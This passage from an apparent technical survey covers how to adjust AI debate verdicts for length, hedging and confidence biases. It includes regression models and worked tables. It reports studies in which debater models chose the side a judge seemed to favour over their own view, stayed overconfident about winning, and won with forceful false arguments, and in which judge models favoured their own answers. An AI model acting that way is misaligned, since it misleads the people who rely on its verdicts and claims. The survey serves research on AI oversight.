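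The regression estimates what would happen at equal length, so it is fairer to compare its results with what people chose when the lengths matched than with their choices between answers of unequal length. The length-controlled figures differ from the matched-length choices by 5.7 points on average and the raw figures by 11.6, so the regression removed about half of the error. Its largest error, 9.5 points too low, is for the answers written to be detailed, relevant and logical, where it may have removed some of the effect of real quality.

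Matching is also harder in a debate. Arguments capped at 150 words would all fall into AdapAlpaca's first band, so the bands would have to be much narrower. And each side has only one argument, so someone would have to rewrite it to the required length. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such rewriting can change meaning or quality.

### Features for a regression on debates

One way to sort the features of an argument is to ask whether a writer could change them without changing any claim, piece of evidence or step of reasoning. A feature is presentation if the writer could, merit if changing it necessarily changes what the argument shows, and doubtful if it can go either way.

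| Feature | How to count it | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings and bold type | Formatting symbols | Presentation | Removing the symbols leaves the words intact |
| Repeated quotation | Quoted words already used in the debate | Presentation | The judge has already seen the evidence |
| Words per round | Words outside quotations | Doubtful | Extra words may be filler or further reasons |
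| Numbered points | Items in numbered lists | Doubtful | Three points may be three reasons or one reason split up |
| Vocabulary variety | MATTR | Doubtful | Variety can come from synonyms or from specific facts |
| Number of quotes | Passages marked as quotations | Doubtful | A debater can cut one passage into several |
| Length of new quotes | Words matched to the source, counted once | Mostly merit | They give the judge evidence it could not otherwise see |
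| Rebuttals | Objections answered, as labelled by a reader | Merit | A sound reply removes a reason to doubt the answer |

The number and length of quotes can give different impressions of the same debater. Khan and colleagues found that Claude models used more quotes than GPT-4 Turbo, the stronger debater, but shorter ones. Repetition distorts both measures. In Michael and colleagues' debates, 35% of the text that AI debaters quoted had already appeared, compared with 3% for human debaters.

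Some evidence suggests that new quotations help the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small Llama model to win debates about stories the judge couldn't read. The number of words it quoted rose by 96%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. However, the human consultants in the study by Michael and colleagues quoted more new text per round than the human debaters did, and their judges were right less often. A genuine quotation can also prove very little. In one Llama debate about whether a family were missionaries, one side's evidence was a character's remark that they could "have all the babies we want".

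Identifying rebuttals requires reading the text. *Argument Collapse* (2026), which compares human and model writing on public debates, labels each paragraph as support, rebuttal, concession or proposal. Models followed a rebuttal with another rebuttal 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people. Counting rebuttal paragraphs doesn't show whether a rebuttal was sound or how many objections it answered.

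A judge may also ignore good rebuttals. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two cases written without either side seeing the other's. Either the models' rebuttals were poor or the judge made little use of them. In the second case, a regression would give rebuttals a coefficient near zero even though they had merit, because coefficients measure what influences the judge.

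An analyst who wants to adjust a single verdict can include all of these features in the regression, so that the effect of the quotes and replies in long arguments isn't attributed to word count. The analyst should then subtract only the presentation terms from the judge's log-odds, and can subtract the doubtful ones as a sensitivity check. The same regression would be a poor measure of a debater's overall strength, because it controls for finding evidence and answering objections, which are part of that strength.

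Collinearity also limits this approach. If every reply takes about sixty words and debaters write little else, the word count is nearly proportional to the number of replies, and we can't tell from the verdicts which one swayed the judge.

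## Confidence, hedging and other epistemic markers

How confidently an argument is worded is harder to adjust for than its length, because confidence can be evidence about the answer. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 90% of the days when they give a 90% chance of rain. When a calibrated forecaster switches from "it will rain" to "it may rain", listeners should become less sure of rain. But a debater told to win may write "certainly" only because the word persuades judges. A regression that counts words treats "certainly" the same whether it expresses calibrated confidence or is there only to persuade.

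### Boosters, hedges, stated probabilities and tone

Epistemic markers are words or phrases that signal certainty (boosters, such as "certainly" and "clearly") or doubt (hedges, such as "perhaps" and "it may be"). A stated probability, such as "I am 80% sure", gives the speaker's confidence as a number. Tone is the overall impression of the speaker's attitude, and it depends on more than these phrases. For example, an argument that states everything flatly can sound forceful without boosters. Arena's sentiment control measures how cheerful or negative an answer sounds, not how confident it sounds.

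Markers also vary in strength. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it began with "I am certain it's", 64% with "I believe it's" and 4% with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". The order isn't always obvious, since "I'm pretty sure it's" scored 52% and "I'm fairly sure it's" 68%. A simple count of boosters ignores these differences. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead gives each hedging phrase a range of perceived confidence, although the estimates come from a group of language models.

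Some hedges change the claim. "The witness may have seen Daniel" is a weaker claim than "the witness saw Daniel", so it proves less, and a judge that gives it less weight isn't biased. "I think the witness saw Daniel" expresses the original claim with less commitment.

### How much a hedge reveals

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how informative unprompted hedges are. Five open-weight models answered 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and one missing a key detail. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. However, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge, so the absence of a hedge was only weak evidence that an answer was correct.

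These results give a rough idea of how much weight a hedge deserves. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Suppose exactly one of two answers is right, each is equally likely to be the right one, and only one is hedged. If hedging depends on nothing but correctness, the odds that the unhedged answer is right are

(0.247 × 0.889) / (0.111 × 0.753) = 2.6

which is 0.97 in log-odds, or a 72% chance. A judge with nothing else to go on should therefore favour the unhedged answer. A judge who has also read the arguments should give the hedge less weight if they already reveal the same weakness.

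Those models were answering questions, whereas a debater usually has to defend an assigned answer. Debaters that can choose a side may still not argue for what they believe. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), models read a description of the judge and then chose a side on moral and other subjective questions. They tended to pick the side the judge seemed likely to favour over the one they had consistently endorsed beforehand. They were more persuasive when defending their own view, so some sign of belief may reach the judge, though not necessarily through firmer wording.

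Debaters are also poor judges of how well they are doing. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 policy debates among ten models. After each of its three speeches, a debater privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so calibrated bets would average 50. The average rose from 72.9 after the opening speeches to 83.3 after the closing ones, even though debaters had by then read the case against them. In 61.7% of debates, both sides' final bets were 75 or higher.

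When models debated copies of themselves, their average bet still rose from 64.1 to 75.2. It rose from 50.0 to 57.1 even when the models were told their chance of winning was exactly 50%. Bluffing doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the opening bets in these self-debates were almost the same when the opponent could see them (63.5) as when they were private (64.1). But the models were betting on winning, not on being right, and the motions had no known correct answer. The AI judges also contradicted one another and themselves, so the study can't show whether the more confident debater usually had the better case.

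### Word lists, classifiers and model ratings

The simplest way to measure markers is to count words from a list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts words such as "might", "perhaps" and "probably" as hedges and words such as "clearly" and "definitely" as boosters. It ignores any match that has a negation in the three words before it. This stops "not definitely" from counting as a booster, but doesn't count it as a hedge, even though it is one.

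The researchers left quotations in because their texts rarely contained any. Debates often contain quotations, and if a debater quotes a witness who said "perhaps it was Daniel", the list counts the witness's hedge as the debater's. Software could remove marked quotations, but the list would still count correct statements of uncertainty as hedges. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) includes a question about what a share price will do next year after rising for years. The correct answer is that it could fall or rise. A word list would count "could" as a hedge, so an adjustment for hedging would treat the substance of the correct answer as style.

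A list of epistemic markers also needs a separate baseline for each language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that 80% of GPT-4o's markers in Mandarin were boosters, compared with 42% in English. In Japanese, 59% of its markers were hedges.

A classifier trained on passages that people have labelled can use context, so it could learn to ignore hedges inside quotations. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that language models need such training to tell strategic hedging from real uncertainty. But the classifier will learn any mistakes in its labels, and people don't always agree on what counts as a hedge. When two people coded answers for Sadi and colleagues, their agreement was at first only 0.498 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They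 reached 1.0 after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again. A classifier trained on another kind of text may also fail on debates, where much of the hedging concerns the opponent's claims.

Asking a language model to assess epistemic markers requires no training data. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) has Gemini 3 Flash list every uncertainty marker in a text, which makes its mistakes easy to find. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 models which of two responses showed more of a given quality. The table shows how often pairs of models agreed about the quality when they preferred the same response overall and when they preferred different ones.

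| Quality | Agreement when they preferred the same response | Agreement when they preferred different responses |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 89% | 89% |
| Confidence | 88% | 84% |
| Assertiveness | 87% | 85% |
| Calibration | 88% | 62% |

Ratings of hedging barely depend on which response a model prefers, so they could serve as a style feature. Ratings of calibration are closely tied to the model's preference, so adjusting for them would partly remove the verdict, which makes them unsuitable. Even for hedging, the models gave a clear rating that stayed the same whichever response came first for only 35% of the pairs, and the agreement figures exclude the rest.

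### Whether judges penalise hedging

Ordinary comparisons can't show whether judges penalise hedging. In Cao and colleagues' data, the response with more confidence was preferred 65% of the time, but the response with more hedging was also preferred 54% of the time. Hedging and confidence are not exact opposites, and a detailed answer may contain more of both. Experimenters therefore add hedges or expressions of confidence to a response while keeping the rest of its content fixed.

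*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced the EMBER benchmark. One part has 823 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. GPT-4o added epistemic markers to the answers, people checked the results, and each judge read every pair in both orders. The table shows how often each judge picked the correct answer, in percent.

| Judge | No markers | Correct answer hedged | Correct answer boosted | Correct hedged, incorrect boosted |
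|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 46.8 | 67.4 | 52.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3 | 58.0 | 70.4 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5 | 72.0 | 83.3 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9 | 86.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 88.3 | 90.9 | 90.3 |

Every judge penalised hedging, though stronger judges penalised it less. Boosters, which express certainty, also counted against an answer, perhaps because some were awkward. In one answer, for example, 5 seconds is "very confidently the same as" 5,000 milliseconds.

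Hedging the correct answer lowered its log-odds of winning by roughly 0.6 with GPT-4o and 1.3 with Llama 3 8B. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, a weight of 0.97 on hedges was justified, so a judge that penalises hedging may be applying a rule that works on ordinary answers. In EMBER no weight was justified, because the researchers had added hedges to correct and incorrect answers alike.

That excuse is weaker in the other part of EMBER, where judges marked single answers against a reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when plain but only 73.7% when hedged. Some of the hedges were strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a strict marker might treat as a refusal to answer. Hedging hardly affected human judges, who were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. But they had the reference answers too, unlike a judge in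 a debate. When people had to decide whether to rely on an answer, hedges made a large difference.

Newer models also penalise hedging. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 machine-learning papers, once in a confident style and once in a cautious one, and told it to keep the scientific content and length the same. Six models then reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10.

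| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Same score | Average scores (confident, cautious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 3.6, 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% | 4.6, 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% | 4.7, 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 39% | 7.2, 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% | 8.0, 7.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% | 6.1, 5.3 |

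With a score of 4.5 as the threshold for acceptance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of the papers and only the cautious version of 2.8%.

The effect comes mostly from hedges. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions below the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions above them. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three reviewers tested, while removing boosters made a clear difference only for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedges per thousand words, about nine times as many as the originals. They also did somewhat worse on an automatic check of factual consistency, so some hedges may have weakened the claims.

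Kharchenko and colleagues found the same pattern in job interview answers. They had seven models score answers with equivalent content on a five-point scale. Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61.

Human preferences may be one source of the penalty for hedging. According to *Relying on the Unreliable*, the people who label training data for chatbots tend to dislike text that expresses uncertainty. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) cites evidence that standard reward models, which learn from such labels, give higher scores to answers that state high confidence.

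### A regression with confidence and correctness

Agarwal and Khanna tested how confident wording affects a model's judgment of opposing arguments. One model explained the correct answer neutrally, another defended a false answer forcefully and without expressing doubt, and a third model of the same family judged them. Both arguments had the same word limit, which ranged from 30 to 300 words. The false argument sometimes won, and the judge was often confident in its mistake. Most of the five judges made the fewest confident mistakes when the limit was 90 to 120 words.

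These results can't show how much the confident wording contributed, because every confident argument was false and every neutral one was true. Two more conditions would help, one with a confident true argument and one with a neutral false argument.

With all four combinations, a regression could estimate the effect of confidence separately for correct and incorrect debaters. Let c be 1 for an argument with firm wording and 0 for a hedged one. Two new terms extend the debate regression from earlier:

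log-odds(A wins) = (β_A − β_B) + d·t + g·z + k + h(c_A − c_B) + m·t(c_A + c_B)

As before, t is +1 if A's answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Firm wording adds h + m to a correct debater's log-odds and h − m to an incorrect debater's, so the coefficient h is the average effect of firmness. The interaction m shows whether the judge rewards firmness more when the debater is right, perhaps because the judge can check some of the claims.

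Like the other terms, the interaction term has to change sign when A and B swap places, so it multiplies t by the sum of the two confidence values. If it used the difference c_A − c_B instead, both factors would change sign and the product would stay the same.

Suppose d is 0.8, h is 0.6 and m is 0.2, and the other terms are zero.

| Correct debater's wording | Incorrect debater's wording | Log-odds that the correct debater wins | Chance |
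|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Firm | 1.2 | 77% |
| Firm | Hedged | 1.6 | 83% |
| Hedged | Firm | 0.4 | 60% |
| Hedged | Hedged | 0.8 | 69% |

The experiment by Agarwal and Khanna covers only the third row, so it can estimate the total of 0.4, but many combinations of d, h and m would give the same total.

Estimating the interaction requires gold labels, a trusted record of which answer was correct, because t is unknown without them. The judge's own verdicts can't replace them, since the aim is to find out whether the judge was misled. Leaving t out also distorts h. If correct debaters always wrote firmly and incorrect ones always hedged, every debate would fall in the second row. A regression without labels would then attribute all 1.6 to firm wording, and subtracting that 1.6 would reduce every verdict to 50%.

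Gold labels can also be used to check whether correct debaters write more firmly than incorrect ones. Firmness can be good evidence even when m is zero, and it can be worthless even when h is large, because h describes only how the judge reacts.

### What one average coefficient does to an honest debater

Suppose a judge subtracts 0.6 from a debater's log-odds for hedging, and the analyst adds it back. The table compares a debater who hedges only when unsure with one who hedges out of habit. Their opponents never hedge, and in every case the judge would give the debater a 70% chance if it didn't hedge either.

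| Debater | Wording | How often the debater is right | Verdict before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges only when unsure | Firm | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Hedges only when unsure | Hedged | 40% | 56% | 70% |
| Hedges out of habit | Firm | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Hedges out of habit | Hedged | 70% | 56% | 70% |

The adjustment corrects the verdicts on the habitual hedger. For the honest debater, it removes the only warning that an answer was weak, so the verdicts match the debater's accuracy less closely. The honest debater wins more debates, but the extra wins come in cases where it is more often wrong than right.

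People sometimes hedge out of habit. Kharchenko and colleagues cite a study of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per thousand words and men 20.3, and other research suggests that such differences don't reflect real uncertainty. Language models may also differ in how readily they hedge.

A single average coefficient can't correct properly for both the habitual hedger and the honest debater. With enough labelled debates, an analyst could instead estimate the weight w that each debater's hedges should carry and correct only for h − w. For the habitual hedger w is 0, so the analyst adds back the full 0.6. For the honest debater w is about 1.25, so the penalty should grow by 0.65, which lowers the verdict on its hedged arguments from 56% to 40%.

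### Leaving confidence alone, adjusting it or scoring it

Leaving confidence unadjusted makes sense if the debaters are roughly calibrated, because the judge then keeps useful information, even if it gives that information the wrong weight. The risk is that a debater can gain by never admitting doubt.

Adjusting for hedging is more defensible when experimenters assign the sides and tell debaters to win, because firm wording then need not reflect what the debater believes. The analyst can test this on a sample of debates with gold labels. If correct and incorrect debaters hedge equally often, hedging carries no information about which side is correct, and the analyst can remove its whole effect. Without labels, the adjusted verdict is useful mainly as a sensitivity check. With or without labels, the analyst should exclude hedges that change the claim from the adjustment.

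Scoring calibration gives debaters a reason to report their confidence honestly. Each debater states a probability p that its answer is correct and later scores 2py − p², where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A debater with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average by stating 60%, but only 0.24 by stating 95%. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model with this score and found that it gave far fewer overconfident wrong answers and was slightly more accurate. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), models trained only to be correct were the most overconfident of those compared.

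*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests penalising the absolute difference between a model's probability and the outcome. This penalty would encourage exaggeration if it were applied to the probabilities debaters state. A debater with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.48 on average by stating 60%, but only 0.40 by claiming to be certain.

Any such score needs gold labels, and training may not fix the problem completely. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and that the stated confidences still clustered around a few high values after training with a calibration reward. In a debate between two opposing answers, the debaters' confidences should add up to no more than 100%, so at least one should be 50% or lower.

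A debater who publicly gives its own answer a 30% chance has practically conceded. It is therefore better to collect the probabilities privately and score them separately from the debate. An analyst can then check how often each debater is right at each level of stated confidence. For debaters told to win, that record is a better guide than how often they write "certainly". Better instructions may also limit how much debaters' confidence rises. When Prasad and Nguyen asked debaters to consider why the opponent might win, their average bet rose by only 3 points over the debate, compared with 10 or 11 in most other versions.

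## Errors that adjustment leaves or introduces

An adjustment can remove real merit, and sometimes the size of a style effect can't be estimated from the verdicts. Even when every feature in the adjustment is pure presentation and the debates contain plenty of information, the analyst may leave out a feature that sways the judge, assume the wrong shape for its effect, or measure it badly. In logistic regression, adding a feature can also change the other coefficients even when there was no bias to remove.

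### Features missing from the regression

Suppose a judge favours length and jargon, so that an extra standard deviation of length adds 0.4 to a debater's log-odds of winning and one of jargon adds 0.5. Length and jargon have a correlation of 0.6 across arguments. If the analyst measures only length, the length coefficient includes part of the jargon effect and is about 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The table shows the result in three debates, where each difference is one standard deviation.

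| A's argument compared with B's | True style effect | Amount subtracted | Bias left in A's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, with more jargon | 0.9 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| Longer, with equal jargon | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Equally long, with more jargon | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

In the second debate, the adjustment penalises A for jargon that A didn't use. In the third, jargon sways the judge as much as it did before the adjustment. The same would be true of any other unmeasured feature, such as presenting the evidence as a vivid story.

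Some biases survive length adjustment. *Play Favorites* (2025) studied self-bias, a judge model's tendency to overrate its own answers. After the researchers controlled for length, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured their own answers.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, study regressions that estimate competitors' strengths along with each judge's sensitivity (how strongly its verdicts respond to differences in quality). They prove that if such a regression omits a feature whose effect is small, the resulting error is proportional to that effect and also depends on how closely the feature is associated with the terms in the regression.

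Their simulation shows that a partial adjustment can mislead. Five simulated judges compared eight chatbots and were biased by position, length and whether an answer came from their own model family. The wordier answer came first 85% of the time. With 10,000 verdicts, adjusting for length alone reduced the typical error in the estimated win probabilities from 11.6 percentage points to 5.3, partly because it also corrected some of the position bias. But the length-only regression ranked the best chatbot first in only 12 of 100 runs, compared with 96 for the regression that adjusted for all three biases.

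Total length can be the wrong feature to adjust for. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), model judges that were told to ignore length when comparing simulated interviews slightly preferred shorter interviews but more clearly preferred longer individual utterances. In a debate with several rounds, an adjustment for total words could therefore miss a preference for long speeches.

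With gold labels, an analyst can test whether a suspected feature still biases the adjusted verdicts. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as the judge's accuracy when the correct answer is longer minus its accuracy when the correct answer is shorter. An analyst can do the same subtraction for jargon, using the adjusted verdicts. If the advantage of arguing for the truth is 0.8 and the arguments are equally long, the judge in the example would be right 79% of the time when the correct side used more jargon and 57% when the wrong side did. A gap that large means the adjustment has missed something, but the test only covers features the analyst thinks to check.

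### The wrong shape for the length effect

A regression that uses the plain difference in word count assumes that every extra word has the same effect. Suppose the effect levels off, as in AlpacaEval's formula, and gaps of 50, 100 and 200 words are equally common. The best-fitting straight line then has a slope of 0.42 per 100 words.

| Extra words | True effect | Straight-line estimate | Bias left |
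|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.21 | +0.19 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.42 | +0.18 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.84 | −0.14 |

After adjustment, the longer of two equally good arguments would still win about 55% of the time at the two smaller length gaps, but only 47% at the largest. These errors nearly cancel across all the debates, so they barely show in the average. The analyst can find them by grouping the debates by length gap and comparing the predicted and actual win rates in each group.

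Yu, Zoh and colleagues (2024), in *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research*, recommend checking what a regression leaves unexplained, or fitting a flexible curve from the start. They warn against dividing a feature into broad categories, which would treat a 10-word gap and a 90-word gap alike. A debate regression could use the cube of the length difference but not its square, because the square stays the same when A and B swap places. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains a small model to learn the curve.

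Scores can have a curved relationship with length even when the overall correlation is weak. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), a model judge's scores had a correlation of at most 0.15 with length, yet the answers that scored 7 were shorter on average than those that scored 6. The best answers may simply have been concise, but a linear adjustment for length would miss the pattern either way.

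The assumed shape of the length effect matters most when one side is always longer. Suppose A always writes either 200 or 400 more words than B, and wins 62% of debates with the smaller gap and 65% with the larger. In log-odds, those rates are about 0.5 and 0.6. A straight line drops by another 0.1 between 200 words and zero, which gives A a 60% chance of winning at equal length. A curve that rises steeply and then levels off could attribute the whole 0.5 to the first 200 words, which gives A a 50% chance. The data can't show which is right, because both fit the two win rates perfectly and no debate took place at equal length.

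Before adjusting to equal length, an analyst should count the debates whose arguments were already close in length. *reWordBench* (2025) tested whether its new reward model won comparisons only because it favoured longer answers. It kept only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than three tokens, which left 100 to 250 pairs in each test, and the new model won 58%, 57% and 52% of them. This method needs no assumption about the shape of length's effect on the verdict, but with so few pairs the margin of error is 6 to 10 points, so the 52% could easily be chance.

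Corrections can also fail on new data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested a length correction for reward models on data unlike those used to develop it. For one model, the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.369 to 0.441, so the correction made the bias worse. Two other tests found no significant change.

### Features measured with error

Software counts words almost perfectly, but adjusting for jargon or confidence usually requires ratings from a language model, and these contain errors. Random errors make a feature look less influential than it is. When it is the only feature in the regression, the estimated coefficient is the true one multiplied by the reliability of the ratings:

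reliability = variance of the true feature / (variance of the true feature + variance of the errors)

*Reflection on modern methods* gives this formula for linear regression. According to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, it is only an approximation in logistic regression and works when the effect or the error is fairly small. If half the variance in the jargon ratings is error, a coefficient of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.25, and subtracting the estimated effect of jargon leaves half the bias on average. The amount subtracted in any single debate is also unreliable, because it depends on that debate's error-prone rating.

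When the adjustment covers several features, the part of one feature's effect that its estimate misses can show up in the estimate for another. The table uses the earlier example of the judge that favors length and jargon, and relies on the linear approximation.

| Features in the regression | Length coefficient | Jargon coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.70 | – |
| Length and a jargon rating with reliability 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
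| Length and a perfect measure of jargon | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The second regression appears to control for jargon, but more than half of the error in the length coefficient remains. If length had no effect, that regression would still give it a coefficient of 0.18, and collecting more debates would make this false result look more certain. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) found false positive rates that approached 100% in some cases and were highest with large samples and moderately reliable measures.

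Errors that aren't random can make a coefficient too large or too small. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that labels with 95% accuracy can still badly bias a regression if the mistakes are related to the other variables. Suppose the rating model tends to label arguments confident when it judges them convincing. The confidence rating then partly measures merit, so its coefficient is too large, and subtracting the estimated effect of confidence also removes some of the effect of merit.

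Rating each argument twice is a simple way to check reliability, which equals the correlation between the two sets of ratings if their errors are independent. Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, also use repeated measurements to correct the coefficient. They measure a feature on separate parts of the data and base the estimate on the variation that the measurements share, because independent errors don't contribute to it. When they reanalysed a study of gendered language in German parliamentary speeches, most effects grew by 50% to 100%.

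This works less well if an analyst gives the same model the same argument twice. The model may misunderstand a technical term both times, and the ratings will then agree more closely than they should. A different model or a human rater is a better second source, though it may still share some of the first model's mistakes.

### Coefficients that change without any bias

Suppose argument A's merit gives it a log-odds advantage of 1.0, which alone would mean a 73% chance of winning. Style is unrelated to merit and is equally likely to add 2 to A's log-odds or subtract 2 from them.

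| Style | Total log-odds for A | A's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Favours A | 3.0 | 95% |
| Favours B | −1.0 | 27% |
| Both, averaging the chances | 0.45 | 61% |

If A wins 61% of the time, a regression that leaves out style estimates A's advantage as 0.45. Adding style raises the estimate to 1.0. Style favours A as often as B, so the increase doesn't correct a bias against A. It occurs because a probability can't exceed 100%. Favourable style raises A's chance of winning by only 22 points, while unfavourable style lowers it by 46, so the two effects don't cancel out when style is left out.

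Statisticians call this non-collapsibility, and it explains why measures based on odds can grow after adjustment, as Smit and colleagues found. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) gives an extreme example in which a randomly assigned treatment multiplies the odds of an outcome by 10 among patients with the same value of another variable, but by only about 1.6 across all patients. Both figures are unbiased, but the first compares similar patients and the second compares whole groups. In the same way, 1.0 describes A's advantage at a given style difference and 0.45 describes its record over all the debates.

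An unchanged coefficient doesn't prove there was no bias, either. Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021), in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*, show that confounding and non-collapsibility can cancel out. To separate them, they recommend inverse probability weighting. In a debate experiment, the analyst would give extra weight to under-represented combinations, such as short correct arguments, until correct and incorrect arguments have the same mix of lengths. The analyst would then estimate the advantage of truth without a length term. The difference between this estimate and the unadjusted one is due to confounding, and any further change when length enters the regression is due to non-collapsibility. In the table's example, style is already balanced, so weighting would leave 0.45 unchanged and show there was no confounding.

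Reporting differences in win probability avoids the problem. If A's merit advantage went from −1.0 to 1.0, A's chance of winning would rise by 22 percentage points on average, whether or not the analyst separated the debates by style.

Position bias causes the same shrinkage, even when a judge reads every pair in both orders. If the style effect in the table were instead a bonus of 2 for whichever argument comes first, averaging the two log-odds would give the correct advantage of 1.0. Averaging the two probabilities, or many yes-or-no verdicts, would still favour the stronger argument, but at 61%, which corresponds to an advantage of only 0.45.

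*OSCAR* shows that for answers of similar quality, the shrinkage factor is close to 1 − D², where D is the rate at which the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the rate at which it picks the second. A bonus of 2 makes D 0.76 and the factor 0.42. In the paper's tests on real judges, averaging over both orders left Llama-4-Scout with 54% of the sensitivity it had when the regression included position. The median judge kept 93%, so the problem is serious only for judges with a strong position bias.

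An analyst who ignores position bias could mistake a judge that has it for one that cannot recognise merit, and discard it. When a judge gives probabilities, averaging the log-odds across the two presentation orders corrects for the bias. When it gives only choices, the regression should include a position term. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, adding that term moved GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1 into first place, which matched the ranking from human votes.

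### Correcting a judge that has no bias

Correction introduces errors even when the judge is unbiased, as in the drop from 86% to 79% for the unbiased judge simulated by Xu and colleagues. The true qualities in that simulation had a standard deviation of 1.25. If half of 30 texts are verbose, the average quality of the verbose and terse texts will typically differ by about 0.46 by chance. The correction removes this difference as if it were bias, which is enough to reorder texts of similar quality.

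Correction can also make real judges less accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 mildly preferred terse texts, and correcting for verbosity lowered its recovery of the best texts from 93% to 87%, although this figure comes from only three pools of texts. A prior that holds the style coefficient closer to zero limits this loss but also reduces the benefit for biased judges. With Llama 3.1 8B, a stronger prior cut the gain from 32 percentage points towards 24.

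When bias is common, the harm from adjustment is often small compared with the benefit. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) applied a length correction to 33 reward models and raised their accuracy by an average of 3.1 points. Four of the models got worse, by about one point at most.

It makes sense to check for a length bias before correcting it, for example with the padded and shortened answers that Soumik used. A judge that prefers the longer version in both cases is responding to length itself. But the padding should resemble what the debaters write, because otherwise a judge like GPT-4o-mini, which dislikes only obvious filler, may pass the test.

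## Word budgets and verified quotes compared with later adjustment

The corrections described so far adjust the verdict without changing the arguments. Debate researchers have more often limited the arguments themselves, so that the judge never has to compare a very long one with a very short one. Khan and colleagues' 2024 study is useful for examining the benefits and drawbacks of such limits because it explains in unusual detail how they were chosen.

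### A tournament between short and long arguments

Khan and colleagues ran into length bias while trying to improve their debaters. In one method, a second model criticised each draft and the debater revised it. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the criticism or the extra length was responsible.

The researchers held a tournament with six debaters, three versions of GPT-4 Turbo and three of Claude 2.1. Each model's three versions had targets of 100, 200 and 300 words per argument. They debated 291 questions about short stories, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and Elo ratings rose with the word target. The researchers concluded that the judge preferred long arguments to shorter, more truthful ones. The ratings only partly support that conclusion, because a 300-word argument also has room for more quotes and reasons.

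For their main experiments, the researchers asked debaters for 100 words and rejected drafts with fewer than 70 or more than 150. They needed a range because models miss their targets. GPT-4 Turbo stayed close to 100 words, but Claude 2.1 sometimes wrote 70 words more than requested. To get enough usable drafts, they generated three times as many as they needed, or 48 per argument for debaters that picked the most persuasive of 16. When too few fell within the range, the software added rejected drafts to reach the required number and shortened any that were too long.

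A range of 70 to 150 words still leaves some room for length bias. If one side writes 150 words and the other 70, the relative difference z is 80/220, or 0.36. With the g of 1.2 from earlier examples, this adds 0.44 to the longer side's log-odds, raising its chance of winning an otherwise even debate from 50% to 61%. Debaters that revised their drafts tended to write longer arguments within the range.

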